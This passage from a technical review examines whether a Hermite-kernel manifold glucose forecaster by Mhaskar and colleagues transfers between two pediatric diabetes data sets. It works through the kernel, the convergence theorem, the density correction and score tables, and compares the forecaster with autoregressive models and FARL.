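- The scaling exponent $\alpha$, which is above 0 and at most 1, allows the kernel to be narrower at the same polynomial degree. Its width is about $n^{-(2-\alpha)}$, so $\alpha = 1$ gives the widest kernel.

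Even the dimension $q$ of the glucose manifold is unknown. Mhaskar and O'Dowd suggest tuning $q$ on validation data. They tried this on simulated magnetic-resonance signals, in which two unknown decay rates generate 100 measurements, so the true dimension is 2. Both $q = 2$ and $q = 3$ worked well, while values further from 2 gave larger errors. The method seems to tolerate a slightly wrong dimension, at least on clean data. But tuning $q$ and $n$ on a source data set is a mild form of training, and the best settings may differ on the target.

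### A worked example

Take $q = 1$ and $n = 2$. The cutoff removes every term except $k = 0$ and $k = 2$, and the kernel is

$$\Phi(r) = \pi^{-1/2}e^{-r^2/2}\Bigl[1 - H(0.707)\bigl(r^2 - \tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The value of $H(0.707)$ depends on which smooth cutoff one picks. A standard choice gives about 0.8, and the kernel then has these values:

| Distance $r$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
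|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Phi(r)$ | 0.790 | 0.597 | 0.205 | −0.073 | −0.137 | −0.036 | −0.00004 |

Suppose the windows lie along a line, and there are three training windows at positions 0, 0.5 and 1, with later glucose readings of 110, 120 and 130 mg/dL. The forecast at position 0.5, right on top of the middle window, is

$$\tfrac13\,(110\times 0.597 + 120\times 0.790 + 130\times 0.597) \approx 79 \text{ mg/dL}.$$

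The forecast should be 120, but it is about 79 (0.66 × 120) because the three kernel weights average 0.66 rather than 1.

Adding two exact copies of the middle window, with the same outcome, raises the forecast there from 79 to 86, even though the copies contain no new information about what happens after such a window. Copying all three windows equally would leave the forecast at 79, because $M$ would grow in proportion. The forecast therefore depends on the share of training windows that lie nearby, as well as on their outcomes.

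Away from the data, the forecast approaches zero, but it takes some strange values on the way. At position 3 it is −11 mg/dL, because the kernel is negative at the distances to all three windows. At position 6 it is about −0.002 mg/dL. A glucose of zero is impossible, and a system that used this output directly would sound a hypoglycemia alarm for any patient whose windows were unlike the training data.

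### The convergence theorem

Three points and $n = 2$ are far from the conditions the method was designed for. More data and a larger $n$ would sharpen the forecast, but it would still depend on how common each window is.

Mhaskar's theorem concerns a smooth, closed manifold of dimension $q$ with no edges. Let $f(x)$ be the average outcome among patients with window $x$, and let $f_0(x)$ be the sampling density, which describes how often windows near $x$ turn up compared with an even spread over the manifold. The outcomes are bounded, the training windows are independent draws, and both $f$ and $f_0$ have smoothness $\gamma$. Roughly, a function with a bounded slope has $\gamma = 1$, and larger values mean smoother functions. If $\alpha < 4/(2+\gamma)$ and

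$$M \geq n^{q(2-\alpha)+2\alpha\gamma}\,\log(n/\delta),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, everywhere on the manifold,

$$\bigl|\hat F_{n,\alpha}(x) - f(x)f_0(x)\bigr| \leq \frac{C}{n^{\alpha\gamma}},$$

where $C$ depends on the manifold, the outcomes and the smoothness of the functions, but not on $n$ or $M$. (Mhaskar's statement has the square root of the logarithm. The proof needs the logarithm itself, which is how O'Dowd (2026), in *Learning Without Training*, a doctoral dissertation, restates the condition.)

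Under the theorem, the manifold assumption greatly reduces the data needed to guarantee a given error. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, halving the error bound requires doubling $n$, which takes about $2^{q+2}$ times as much data. This is about 16 times as much on a two-dimensional manifold, but 512 times as much if the windows fill all seven dimensions. The theorem also covers new windows, including those of new patients, as long as they lie on the manifold. The graph method has no such guarantee for patients outside its graph.

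### The density factor

The raw formula converges to $f(x)f_0(x)$, but a patient needs $f(x)$. The two are equal only if $f_0 = 1$ everywhere, which requires uniform sampling from a manifold whose total volume is 1. On a curve of length 10 with evenly spread windows, for example, the formula converges to a tenth of $f$. No clinical data set samples its manifold uniformly, since patients spend more time in some glucose patterns than in others.

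The raw formula's forecasts depend on the source's mix of patients, which matters a great deal for transfer. Suppose patients in two data sets respond identically, so that the same window leads to the same average outcome, but one window is three times as common in the first data set as in the second. This is pure covariate shift, usually the easiest kind of shift to handle. A perfectly trained neural network would give the same forecast for that window whichever data set it was trained on, but the raw formula trained on the first data set converges to a forecast three times as high as the formula trained on the second. This is odd for a method recommended because it does not depend on the source. Mhaskar and colleagues use the formula for glucose without dividing by the density.

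### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem bounds the error only on the manifold from which the training windows came, although the formula produces a number for any window. The argument for moving the predictor to a different manifold seems to depend on the bound holding wherever the formula produces a number. Computing a forecast doesn't require a description of the source manifold, but the forecast depends on where the training windows lie, and they are a sample of that manifold. If the target windows are far from the training windows, the forecast is close to zero, as in the worked example. If they are close, the forecast may be good, but then the two data sets largely share a region, and there is little reason to treat their manifolds as different. O'Dowd treats carrying a function from one data space to another as a separate problem with its own theory.

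Even on a single manifold, glucose data don't meet the theorem's conditions very well. Overlapping windows are not independent draws, and a surface of glucose windows presumably has edges, since sensors report only a limited range. Edges also affect Mhaskar's own example. He reconstructs a function along a helix from 1,024 noisy samples with $n = 64$, and notes an "end point effect" in the errors because the helix has two ends. The samples are uniform along the curve, so the example doesn't test the density factor.

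Sensor noise is harder to assess. Mhaskar treats a window slightly off the manifold as a point on the manifold plus noise, and counts that noise as part of the error in the outcome. But the theorem's formula uses distances from the clean points, which nobody observes in practice.

### The 2024 version on a sphere

O'Dowd lists three drawbacks of the Hermite formula. The polynomial degree grows like $n^2$, but the accuracy improves only with a power of $n$. Hermite functions become numerically unstable far from the origin, where the bell curve is tiny. The formula also puts its origin at each new window, so it combines different functions for every forecast.

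Mhaskar and O'Dowd avoid these problems by moving the data onto a sphere. In one of their examples they add an extra coordinate equal to 1 to each input and divide by the length of the result, which puts every input on a unit sphere with one more dimension. The new kernel replaces Hermite functions with ultraspherical polynomials, which play a similar role on a sphere:

$$\Phi_{n,q}(t) = \sum_{\ell<n} d_\ell\,H(\ell/n)\,R_\ell(t).$$

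Here $R_\ell$ is the ultraspherical polynomial of degree $\ell$ for dimension $q$, scaled so that $R_\ell(1) = 1$, and $d_\ell$ is the number of independent waves of that degree on a $q$-dimensional sphere. The forecast for an input $x$ is the average of $y_j\,\Phi_{n,q}(x\cdot x_j)$ over the training data. The product $x\cdot x_j$ measures how close the two points are on the sphere, because it is the cosine of the angle between them. The polynomials have degree about $n$ instead of $n^2$. For $\gamma < 2$, the error shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$ once $M$ exceeds a multiple of $n^{q+2\gamma}\log(n/\delta)$, which matches the Hermite result with $\alpha = 1$.

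The new estimator still converges to $f f_0$. What the 2024 paper adds is a way to estimate the density with the same kernel. If every outcome is 1, then $f = 1$ and the formula converges to $f_0$. In their numerical examples, Mhaskar and O'Dowd therefore divide one sum by the other:

$$\frac{\sum_j y_j\,\Phi_{n,q}(x\cdot x_j)}{\sum_j \Phi_{n,q}(x\cdot x_j)}.$$

The division also cancels any constant that comes from the manifold's volume. In the worked example, applying it to the Hermite kernel gives exactly 120 at position 0.5, with or without the extra copies. This is a large improvement for transfer because the limit no longer depends on the source's sampling density.

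It works only where the source has enough data, though. If the first sum (divided by $M$) misses $f f_0$ by $e_1$ and the second misses $f_0$ by $e_2$, the corrected forecast misses $f$ by

$$\frac{e_1 - f e_2}{f_0 + e_2}.$$

Where $f_0$ is small, small errors become large. Because the kernel can be negative, the denominator can come close to zero between the data and the empty space beyond. In the worked example this happens at position 2, where the corrected forecast is about −516 mg/dL. At position 6 the corrected forecast is 129 mg/dL, close to the outcome of the nearest training window. That looks plausible, and a user can't tell from it how far away the data are. The raw formula fades to zero there, which a careful user could treat as a warning.

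The corrected formula closely resembles the older Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which computes the same kind of ratio with a positive kernel. Mhaskar and O'Dowd compared that estimator with the undivided sphere formula on a function around a circle, using 8,192 evenly spaced noiseless training points. They set $n$ so that the two methods had almost the same RMSE. The sphere formula had a smaller error at over 90% of the test points but a larger maximum error, with its largest errors around the two places where the function is less smooth. This supports using negative weights when the data are clean, but it doesn't show that they help with a few thousand noisy glucose windows, where sensor error probably matters more than saturation.

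The paper's magnetic-resonance example adds noise to the inputs, which pushes them off the manifold. The forecasts were nearly as good as without noise when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 50 decibels (noise below about 0.3% of the signal), and they got worse as the noise grew. Glucose sensors are much noisier than that. Choosing too large an $n$ can also make forecasts worse. In the same example, with 8,192 training points, the largest error was higher at $n = 128$ than at $n = 64$, probably because of overfitting.

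Running the Hermite formula requires all the training windows and outcomes, so sharing the predictor with another hospital means sharing patient records. In the sphere version, a fixed list of coefficients can replace those records, though the list can be long. For seven-reading windows and $n = 8$, it has 5,148 entries before pruning, nearly as many as the 5,542 readings in data set D.

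## Did that predictor transfer between two glucose data sets?

The Hermite predictor partly transferred between the two data sets. Mhaskar and colleagues trained it on each of two groups of children with type 1 diabetes, sets D and J, and tested it on the other. When glucose was low or normal, training on the other group reduced accuracy only slightly. When glucose was high, the predictor trained on J was 9 to 18 percentage points less accurate on D than one trained on D, while the predictor trained on D was almost as accurate on J as one trained on J. The experiment's design also makes a small loss of accuracy in the low range likely, for reasons mostly unrelated to manifolds.

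### The two groups of children

Both sets come from the Diabetes Research in Children Network (DirecNet). In an overview of its work, DirecNet (2005) lists seven study protocols and five clinical centers, in Colorado, Iowa, Florida, California and Connecticut. The protocols include tests of sensor accuracy, a randomized trial of a glucose-measuring watch, and two studies of exercise and hypoglycemia. DirecNet doesn't identify them by letter in that list, and Mhaskar and colleagues don't explain which studies the labels D and J refer to.

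Mhaskar and colleagues almost certainly used set D for their 2017 predictor, because the 2017 method's 30-minute scores on D match, to the second decimal, the ones they had already published. In 2017 they described the study as lasting roughly 26 hours. An unbroken record of that length would have 312 readings, but children in D average 222, so the records probably have gaps. A seven-reading window that straddles a gap covers more than 30 minutes, and they don't mention how they treated such windows.

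Knowing the protocols would help to explain the shift between the two sets. Several of the reports that DirecNet lists concern hypoglycemia that researchers induced with insulin, or glucose after exercise. If D comes from such a study, its share of low readings, about three times that in J, is partly a result of what the researchers had the children undergo. The sensors may differ too, since one DirecNet report compares an original and a modified version of a sensor using data from two studies. Readings range from 40 to 356 mg/dL in D and from 48.07 to 390.93 mg/dL in J. Sensors normally report whole numbers, so somebody may have averaged, interpolated or converted the readings in J beforehand.

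The mean glucose values, 128 and 164 mg/dL, are a little over half a standard deviation apart, and the two sets cover nearly the same range, so the distribution shift is real but moderate. Mhaskar and colleagues didn't estimate the dimension of either manifold or test whether the two sets lie on different ones. Their abstract makes the milder claim that training and test data "may come from different distributions", which is true of D and J. They also don't report checking whether any child took part in both studies, which is possible within a single research network.

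### The procedure

The same-dataset test that Mhaskar and colleagues describe uses the 25 children in one set, all under 18, and works as follows:

1. Pair every seven-reading window with the reading 30, 60 or 90 minutes later.
2. Pick half of the children at random for training and keep the rest for testing.
3. Sort the training windows into three groups according to the later reading: low, normal and high, with the usual cutoffs at 70 and 180 mg/dL. Each group supplies the data for its own Hermite estimator.
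4. Rescale all readings so that the lowest and highest values in the training windows become −1/2 and 1/2.
5. Send each test window to one of the three estimators according to its latest reading, and compute the forecast.
6. Grade the forecasts with PRED-EGA, then repeat everything with a new random split, 100 times in all, and average the grades.

In the cross-dataset test, Mhaskar and colleagues trained the predictor on children from one data set and tested it on children from the other. They left insulin doses and meal records out of its inputs because people often enter these by hand and get them wrong.

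### Scores at home and away

The table gives the percentage of forecasts that PRED-EGA grades as accurate, grouped by the child's actual glucose. "Own" means the predictor was trained on other children from the same data set, and "other" means it was trained on the other data set.

| Test set and horizon | Low, own | Low, other | Normal, own | Normal, other | High, own | High, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
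| D, 30 min | 85.05 | 85.85 | 84.96 | 85.51 | 64.18 | 54.95 |
| D, 60 min | 80.44 | 85.05 | 82.78 | 79.86 | 63.83 | 45.73 |
| D, 90 min | 80.60 | 78.01 | 80.19 | 79.65 | 56.07 | 43.18 |
| J, 30 min | 82.80 | 82.18 | 84.30 | 79.72 | 75.33 | 74.19 |
| J, 60 min | 84.27 | 88.08 | 75.43 | 73.50 | 63.13 | 63.90 |
| J, 90 min | 71.07 | 74.79 | 73.64 | 67.83 | 60.28 | 57.70 |

Mhaskar and colleagues call the cross-dataset results comparable to the same-dataset ones, and even better for hypoglycemia. This is fair for most of the table. The two scores are within 5 points in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the predictor trained on the other set scores higher in 6. For low readings in D at 30 minutes, for example, 85.05% of predictions are accurate after training on D and 85.85% after training on J. The claim about hypoglycemia holds in four of six cases.

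The predictor transfers poorly from J to high readings in D. At 60 minutes, accuracy on these readings falls from 63.83% to 45.73% when the predictor is trained on J instead of D, a transfer gap of 18 points. The gaps at 30 and 90 minutes are 9 and 13 points. From D to J, the gaps for high readings are only 1.1, −0.8 and 2.6 points. For normal readings, the asymmetry is weaker and reversed. Training on D lowers accuracy on J by 2 to 6 points, while training on J lowers accuracy on D by at most 3.

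Averaging over the three ranges would hide nearly all of this. Weighting each range by its share of readings gives a transfer gap of 1.0 to 4.4 points on D and 0.7 to 4.2 on J, which looks small and symmetric. High readings make up only a sixth of D, so a large loss on them barely changes the average.

"Comparable" refers to accurate and benign forecasts combined, so the percentage of erroneous forecasts, which are potentially dangerous, is the more direct check.

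| Test set and horizon | Low, own | Low, other | Normal, own | Normal, other | High, own | High, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, 30 min | 1.61 | 1.92 | 3.11 | 3.01 | 12.93 | 20.84 |
| D, 60 min | 7.23 | 2.65 | 5.63 | 9.55 | 15.25 | 35.75 |
| D, 90 min | 9.35 | 12.58 | 9.85 | 10.19 | 28.49 | 44.46 |
| J, 30 min | 10.60 | 0.23 | 4.80 | 6.24 | 13.19 | 9.51 |
| J, 60 min | 10.07 | 1.85 | 13.46 | 12.09 | 28.38 | 24.46 |
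| J, 90 min | 22.99 | 14.85 | 17.36 | 18.97 | 33.42 | 31.75 |

The asymmetry is larger for dangerous errors. Training on J instead of D raises the rate of these errors for high readings in D at 60 minutes from 15% to 36%. When tested on J, however, the predictor trained on D makes fewer dangerous errors than the one trained on J in seven of nine cases. For low readings at 30 minutes, its rate is 0.23%, compared with 10.60% for the other.

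When a predictor trained on another data set beats the local one, this suggests that the local one had too little training data. J contains only about 250 low readings, so half of its children supply roughly 125 training windows that lead to a low reading, and many of those windows overlap. D contains about 750 low readings. Using a predictor trained on D is therefore a sensible way to forecast hypoglycemia in J, though any method that benefits from more examples might gain in the same way.

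J has more than twice as many high readings as D (about 2,200 against 920), so a shortage of examples can't explain the loss on high readings in D. Mhaskar and colleagues don't comment on the asymmetry. A few children may account for much of the asymmetry. Their 2017 paper mentions one child with only 5 of 194 readings above 180, so the high readings in D must come disproportionately from the others. The loss appears at all three horizons, which makes an accident less likely, but the three tests use the same children.

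### The baselines

For comparison, Mhaskar and colleagues trained a neural network with MATLAB's Deep Learning Toolbox. After training on J, it was accurate for 0.01% of the low readings in D at 30 minutes, compared with 85.85% for the Hermite predictor, which ignores the manifold. Transfer explains little of this gap, because the network could barely forecast hypoglycemia even in the data set it was trained on. It was accurate for 0.24% of low readings in D when trained on D, and for 0.06% in J when trained on J.

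Something was wrong with the network or with how it was trained. Low readings are uncommon, so a network that minimizes its average error can do fairly well by keeping its forecasts near the middle, and this one may have done that. Common remedies include giving low readings more weight in training or training a separate network for each range. The Hermite predictor had separate estimators for the three ranges and, as far as the description goes, the network did not. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the type of model from the effect of sorting by range.

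The network transferred better than the Hermite predictor outside the low range. In 11 of 12 cases, its accuracy on normal and high readings was higher after training on the other data set than on the same one. For example, its accuracy on normal readings in D at 30 minutes rose from 83.42% to 90.91%. If a small transfer gap were evidence that a method doesn't depend on its source manifold, that evidence would be stronger for the network than for the Hermite predictor in these two ranges, although nobody designed the network to be independent of its source manifold.

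Fully Adaptive Regularized Learning (FARL), a glucose forecaster from 2012, provides a more informative comparison. Mhaskar and colleagues ran its original code and settings on D and J without adjusting anything, so its scores also show how a predictor does on data it wasn't fitted to. They nevertheless treat the network as the only method directly comparable with theirs. The accuracy of all three on high readings was:

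| Method | D, 30 min | D, 60 min | D, 90 min | J, 30 min | J, 60 min | J, 90 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermite, trained on the other set | 54.95 | 45.73 | 43.18 | 74.19 | 63.90 | 57.70 |
| Network, trained on the other set | 50.43 | 52.37 | 56.35 | 60.47 | 60.94 | 58.85 |
| FARL, unadjusted | 55.45 | 48.57 | 46.17 | 73.95 | 67.56 | 61.96 |

FARL was more accurate than the transferred Hermite predictor in five of the six columns. It was ahead on normal readings in J at every horizon, but behind on normal readings in D. On low readings it was far behind everywhere, with 47% against 85% on D at 60 minutes. Hypoglycemia is therefore almost the only reason to prefer the Hermite predictor. It is the most urgent range to predict correctly, but also the range where the design needs the most scrutiny.

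Their 2017 method was slightly better than the new one for low readings in D at 30 minutes (88.72% against 85.05%). Mhaskar and colleagues point out that the 2017 method had all the windows available from the outset. They don't mention that its scores average over every child in the data set, including the half whose outcomes it had trained on. The 2021 paper repeats those scores beside the new method's results, which cover only held-out children, so the new method may well be better for these readings.

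The experiment has no persistence baseline, which would forecast glucose by repeating each child's last reading. The nearest substitute is a 2013 method that estimates the current slope from each child's own readings and extends it in a straight line. Its 90-minute forecasts were accurate for 28% of normal readings in D. Extending a noisy slope that far is a poor way to forecast glucose, and a persistence baseline would probably have been harder to beat. Anyone could compute one from the public DirecNet files. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 85% accuracy in hypoglycemia comes from children who were already low and stayed low.

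### Sorting by the future, then by the present

The missing baseline matters more because the predictor has a form of persistence built in. In training, windows go to the low, normal or high estimator according to the later reading. In testing, the later reading is not yet available, so the current reading determines the estimator. Mhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by the later reading would be ideal and call the current reading the next best available measurement. The substitution assumes that a child's glucose will be in the same range at the forecast time as it is now.

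A wearer most needs a warning when glucose is about to fall into hypoglycemia, as when a child at 85 mg/dL and falling will reach 60 in half an hour. That child's window goes to the normal estimator, which trained only on windows that led to readings above 70, because the sorting sent every window that ended in hypoglycemia to the low estimator. An ordinary weighted average of its training outcomes would therefore always be above 70. The Hermite formula can produce lower forecasts because its weights needn't add up to 1, but those forecasts would not be based on any examples of glucose falling that low.

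The opposite case is a child whose glucose is 65, who has just drunk some juice and will be at 110 half an hour later. That window goes to the low estimator, whose training outcomes are all 70 or less. PRED-EGA sorts errors by actual glucose, so it counts the resulting mistake under normal readings, and the mistake doesn't worsen the hypoglycemia score.

The 2017 predictor avoided this mismatch. It sorted its training windows by a 5-minute forecast, which can be computed from the window alone, and used a fourth estimator, trained on all the windows, to choose among the three range-specific forecasts.

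Sorting also helps explain why transfer looks so good in the low range. The low estimator's training outcomes all lie between 40 and 70 mg/dL in D and between 48 and 70 in J. As long as its weights add up to roughly 1, it will forecast about 60 whichever children it trained on. The high estimator's outcomes span 176 mg/dL in D and 211 in J, so the source can make much more difference, and the one large loss occurred at high readings. The child's current reading and fixed thresholds determine which estimator is used, and neither comes from the source data. Some of the agreement between "own" and "other" scores therefore arises because the two predictors share the same sorting rule.

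The Hermite predictor's accuracy on low readings at longer horizons remains hard to explain. Forecasts normally get worse as the horizon grows, and those of the other methods did. On low readings in J, FARL's accuracy fell from 70% at 30 minutes to 42% at 60, and the 2017 method's fell from 72% to 36%. The Hermite predictor's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.80% to 84.27%. On D, it was still accurate for 80.60% of low readings at 90 minutes. Under the sorting rule, a low reading gets its forecast from the low estimator only if the child was already low 90 minutes earlier. So either most low readings in D followed a low reading 90 minutes earlier, or the other two estimators often produced low forecasts although they had trained on no low outcomes.

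Mhaskar and colleagues noted in 2017 that long lows are common in children with type 1 diabetes, which makes the first possibility more plausible. But if lows in D usually lasted that long, FARL should have identified more than 36% of them at 90 minutes. The paper doesn't report how many low readings came from windows that were already low, which would show whether the first possibility is correct.

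### Scaling and unreported settings

Rescaling by the training extremes probably does little harm to transfer, even though target readings can fall outside the source range. With all of D's children in training, the highest reading in J would be rescaled to about 0.61, above the source maximum of 0.5. But the Hermite formula uses only distances between windows, so shifting every reading by the same amount has no effect. Only the difference in scale matters, and it is small. The full span of readings is 316 mg/dL in D and 343 in J, a difference of about 8%, which is equivalent to making the kernel slightly wider or narrower. However, a single sensor spike in one child can set the scale for everyone.

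Other choices could matter more, and Mhaskar and colleagues leave several of them open:

- They give no value for the manifold dimension $q$, although it is the one fact about the manifold that their method requires.
- They chose the degree $n$ for each of the three estimators from the range 3 to 7, with the scaling exponent $\alpha$ fixed at 1, but they don't explain how they chose it, or whether it changed between horizons or data sets.
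- They don't state whether the choice of $n$ for the cross-dataset tests used any outcomes from the target set. If it did, those tests were not strictly zero-shot, meaning with no fitting to the target at all.
- They don't state how many source children they used for training in the cross-dataset tests.

The degree matters because the formula doesn't divide by the density of the training windows. For $q = 2$, the kernel is about five times as high at $n = 7$ as at $n = 3$. With so few windows, changing $n$ can change the overall size of the forecasts as well as their detail. If Mhaskar and colleagues picked the values that scored best on the test children, all the Hermite scores are somewhat too high.

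The data sets are too small for the convergence theorem to give much assurance. For $q = 2$, smoothness $\gamma = 1$ and 95% confidence, the published condition, which uses the square root of the logarithm, requires about 160 independent training windows at $n = 3$ and about 5,300 at $n = 7$. The proof needs the full logarithm, which raises these numbers to about 330 and 11,900. D and J together have 11,379 readings, and the low estimator for J has roughly 125 overlapping windows. The predictor may still forecast well, but the evidence for that has to come from its scores.

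The number of source children directly affects the transfer gap. The same-dataset tests trained on half of the 25 children and tested on the other half, while the cross-dataset tests could have trained on all 25 from the source. The network's scores are some evidence that they used more than half. In same-dataset tests at 30 minutes, its accuracy on normal readings in D rose from 78% with 30% of the children in training to 83% with half and 90% with nine tenths. When trained on J, it reached 91% on D. The same-dataset figures for J were 75%, 81% and 88%, and the network trained on D reached 89%. These cross-dataset scores are about what training on 25 children would produce if the source hardly mattered.

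If the borrowed predictors did train on more children, it is fairer to compare them with local predictors trained on nine tenths of the children, which Mhaskar and colleagues report for 30 minutes only. On D, the Hermite predictor trained this way was accurate for 86.77% of low, 86.34% of normal and 65.20% of high readings. On J, the figures were 87.67%, 81.43% and 76.40%. This local predictor is more accurate than the borrowed one in all six comparisons, by about 1 to 2 percentage points in four of them, 5.5 points for low readings in J and 10 points for high readings in D.

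## Do other glucose forecasters work across devices, studies and types of diabetes?

Other glucose forecasters mostly do transfer at horizons of up to half an hour. Those that use only past glucose have transferred between sensors, studies and types of diabetes, usually with less than 10% more error than models fitted to the target data. This is partly because glucose changes slowly, so almost any sensible rule for extending the curve works for anyone. At longer horizons, forecasts depend more on the individual, and there is less good evidence about transfer.

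### Universal autoregressive models

An autoregressive model forecasts the next glucose reading as a weighted sum of the previous ones. In *Universal glucose models for predicting subcutaneous glucose concentration in humans* (2010), Gani, Gribok and colleagues fitted each 30-weight model to one person's readings and used it to forecast other people's glucose 30 minutes ahead. Their data came from three studies, each with a different sensor. Two enrolled people with type 1 diabetes, and the third enrolled people with type 2, in which the body still makes insulin but responds poorly to it.

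Models fitted to other people's data, including data from the other studies, forecast a person's glucose with errors indistinguishable from those of the person's own model. More than 99% of forecasts fell in zone A of the Clarke error grid, its most accurate zone. Gani and colleagues concluded that age, sensor and type of diabetes made no difference, so one "universal" model could work for everyone.

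However, they had filtered the readings beforehand. *Predicting Human Subcutaneous Glucose Concentration in Real Time* (Lu, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2011), by several of the same researchers, tested the idea under conditions closer to real use. It used data from 34 people in the three studies: 9 adults and 18 children and teenagers with type 1 diabetes, and 7 adults with type 2. The researchers fitted a six-weight model to each person's first 2,000 minutes of data (about 33 hours) and forecast the next 2,000 minutes. For each person's borrowed model, they averaged the weights from the other 33 people's models. The table gives the average RMSE in mg/dL.

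| Horizon | All readings, own model | All readings, borrowed model | Hypoglycemia, own model | Hypoglycemia, borrowed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 8.97 | 8.97 | 9.93 | 12.97 |
| 20 min | 16.06 | 15.69 | 13.46 | 15.32 |

Using a model fitted to other people's data did not detectably increase error over all readings. During hypoglycemia, however, the model's error was 31% higher for forecasts 10 minutes ahead and 14% higher for forecasts 20 minutes ahead. Lu and colleagues call the overall increase in error "arguably very small" and don't discuss the results for low glucose.

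The design also favors the borrowed model, which uses data from 33 people, while the local model uses only a day and a half of data from one person. The borrowed model also benefits because some of the 33 were in the same study as that person and used the same sensor, so this test doesn't isolate transfer between devices as the 2010 test did.

### One forecast by hand

With the average weights, the forecast for the next reading, 5 minutes ahead, is

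$$\hat y_{n+1} = 4.96\,y_n - 10.63\,y_{n-1} + 12.62\,y_{n-2} - 8.78\,y_{n-3} + 3.39\,y_{n-4} - 0.57\,y_{n-5}.$$

Suppose a person's glucose has fallen steadily through 135, 130, 125, 120, 115 and 110 mg/dL. The forecast is

$$545.60 - 1222.45 + 1514.40 - 1097.50 + 440.70 - 76.95 = 103.80 \text{ mg/dL}.$$

A straight line would reach 105. Nearly all of the difference comes from the published weights adding up to 0.99 instead of 1, perhaps through rounding.

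The forecast is a small difference between large numbers, so a small sensor error can change it a lot. If the sensor reads 111 mg/dL instead of 110, the forecast rises by 4.96, to 108.76. To forecast further ahead, the model uses each forecast as the next reading, so the error grows. The same 1 mg/dL error changes the 10-minute forecast by about 14 mg/dL and the 20-minute forecast by about 50. Persistence would be off by 1 mg/dL at every horizon.

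### How much of the universality comes from smoothing?

These weights work only on very smooth data. Before fitting them, Lu and colleagues smoothed each person's readings with Tikhonov regularization, which balances fitting the readings closely against keeping the curve smooth. They set it to remove all fluctuations with a period shorter than an hour.

In earlier work, the researchers' group had smoothed the test readings this way too. The smoothed value at 8:30 then depends on the readings at 8:35 and 8:40, so the input contains some information about the readings to be forecast. In a 2009 study of type 1 diabetes, forecasts from such data had an average error of 1.8 mg/dL at 30 minutes and lagged behind the true curve by only 0.2 minutes.

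A wearable device can't smooth readings this way because the later readings don't exist yet. For the real-time test, Lu and colleagues replaced the input smoothing with a Kalman filter, which blends each new reading with the model's prediction. The average error rose to 8.97 mg/dL, five times as large as before, even though the horizon was only a third as long. The 20-minute forecasts lagged by more than 9 minutes, so they gave only about 11 minutes of warning. The researchers put the effective horizon at about 10 minutes. Even this test was somewhat lenient, since they measured the errors against smoothed readings.

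The smoothing probably also produced part of the universality. It removes the fast fluctuations from every record, leaving a gentle curve over the 25 minutes that six readings span. A standard way to continue such a curve is to extend a polynomial through the six points, which gives the weights 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1 whatever the curve measures. The published weights have the same alternating signs and are 17% to 43% smaller in magnitude. A smoothed temperature record would probably yield similar weights.

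The models would also have been universal without smoothing, for an even simpler reason. Lu and colleagues report that autoregressive models fitted to raw readings become "trivial, random-walk models", which forecast that glucose will stay where it is. This forecast, called persistence, transfers perfectly because it includes nothing specific to any person.

The result still has some value, because the weights varied between people (the third weight had a standard deviation of 2.09 around its mean of 12.62), yet swapping them made no difference on average. But to show that a model of glucose had transferred, and not just a rule for extending smooth curves, the researchers would have needed to score the forecasts against raw readings and include a persistence baseline.

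Transfer worked less well in an older experiment with two patients. *A meta-learning approach to the regularized learning* (Naumova, Pereverzyev and Sivananthan, 2012) reproduces the scores of an autoregressive model from 2007. At 30 minutes, an average of 87.7% of forecasts fell in zone A when each patient had their own model, compared with 83.3% when the models were swapped. At 60 minutes, the averages were 69.6% and 62.5%. The gap grew from 4.4 to 7.1 percentage points with the longer horizon, though two patients are weak evidence.

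### FARL

Naumova and colleagues designed FARL, which rivaled the Hermite predictor on high readings in sets D and J, to be portable. It forecasts by fitting a new curve to each person's last 25 or 30 minutes of readings and extending it. Only the rule for how flexible the curve should be comes from the training patient.

The curve's flexibility depends on a kernel, which compares two times $t$ and $\tau$:

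$$K(t,\tau) = (t\tau)^{\omega_1} + \omega_2 e^{-\omega_3(t-\tau)^2}.$$

The first term allows broad trends and the second allows local bends. A fourth setting, $\lambda$, controls how closely the curve must follow the readings. Naumova and colleagues learn the rule for choosing these settings in three steps:

1. For each training window, search for the settings with which a curve fitted to the past half hour best predicts the next half hour. The search penalizes missed hypoglycemia and hyperglycemia heavily.
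2. Summarize the window by two numbers, the slope and intercept of the straight line that fits it best.
3. Learn four smooth functions that convert those two numbers into the four settings.

For a new person, FARL computes the slope and intercept, looks up the settings and fits the curve. It was trained on only 24 windows from a single day of one patient's readings. The researchers then applied it, without adjustment, to several days of data from ten patients in Montpellier and Prague. Their results include the training patient, although they describe the ten as other patients.

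At 30 minutes, 94.4% of the training patient's forecasts fell in zone A, compared with an average of 91.0% for the other nine patients. At 60 minutes the figures were 76.0% and 75.0%, and at 75 minutes they were almost equal. There is little sign that FARL had specialized in its one training patient, although nobody trained separate versions on the other nine for comparison.

How the rule generalizes from its 24 training windows matters much more at 60 minutes than at 30. Naumova and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that copies the settings of the most similar training window. Averaged over all ten patients, the simpler rule put 89.4% of predictions in zone A at 30 minutes, compared with 91.3% for the original rule, but only 52.6% at 60 minutes, compared with 75.1%.

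A second trial tested transfer between sensors. FARL had been trained on data from an Abbott sensor that reports every 10 minutes, and the six patients in this trial wore a DexCom sensor that reports every 5. Staff provoked high and low glucose with exercise and with insulin doses 30% above or below normal, and drew blood every few minutes to measure glucose directly. By the PRED-EGA measure, 82% of FARL's forecasts for 20 minutes ahead were accurate in the low range, 82% in the normal range and 91% in the high range. The DexCom sensor's own readings, judged against the same blood tests, were accurate 90%, 89% and 89% of the time.

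That is good for a forecast, since the sensor only has to measure current glucose. But FARL made more dangerous errors in hypoglycemia (13% against 4%). Unlike the autoregressive models, FARL used raw readings, so smoothing can't explain its portability. A better explanation is that little of a FARL forecast comes from the training patient, who supplies only four functions. The curve comes from the new person's readings.

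### New patients or new data sets?

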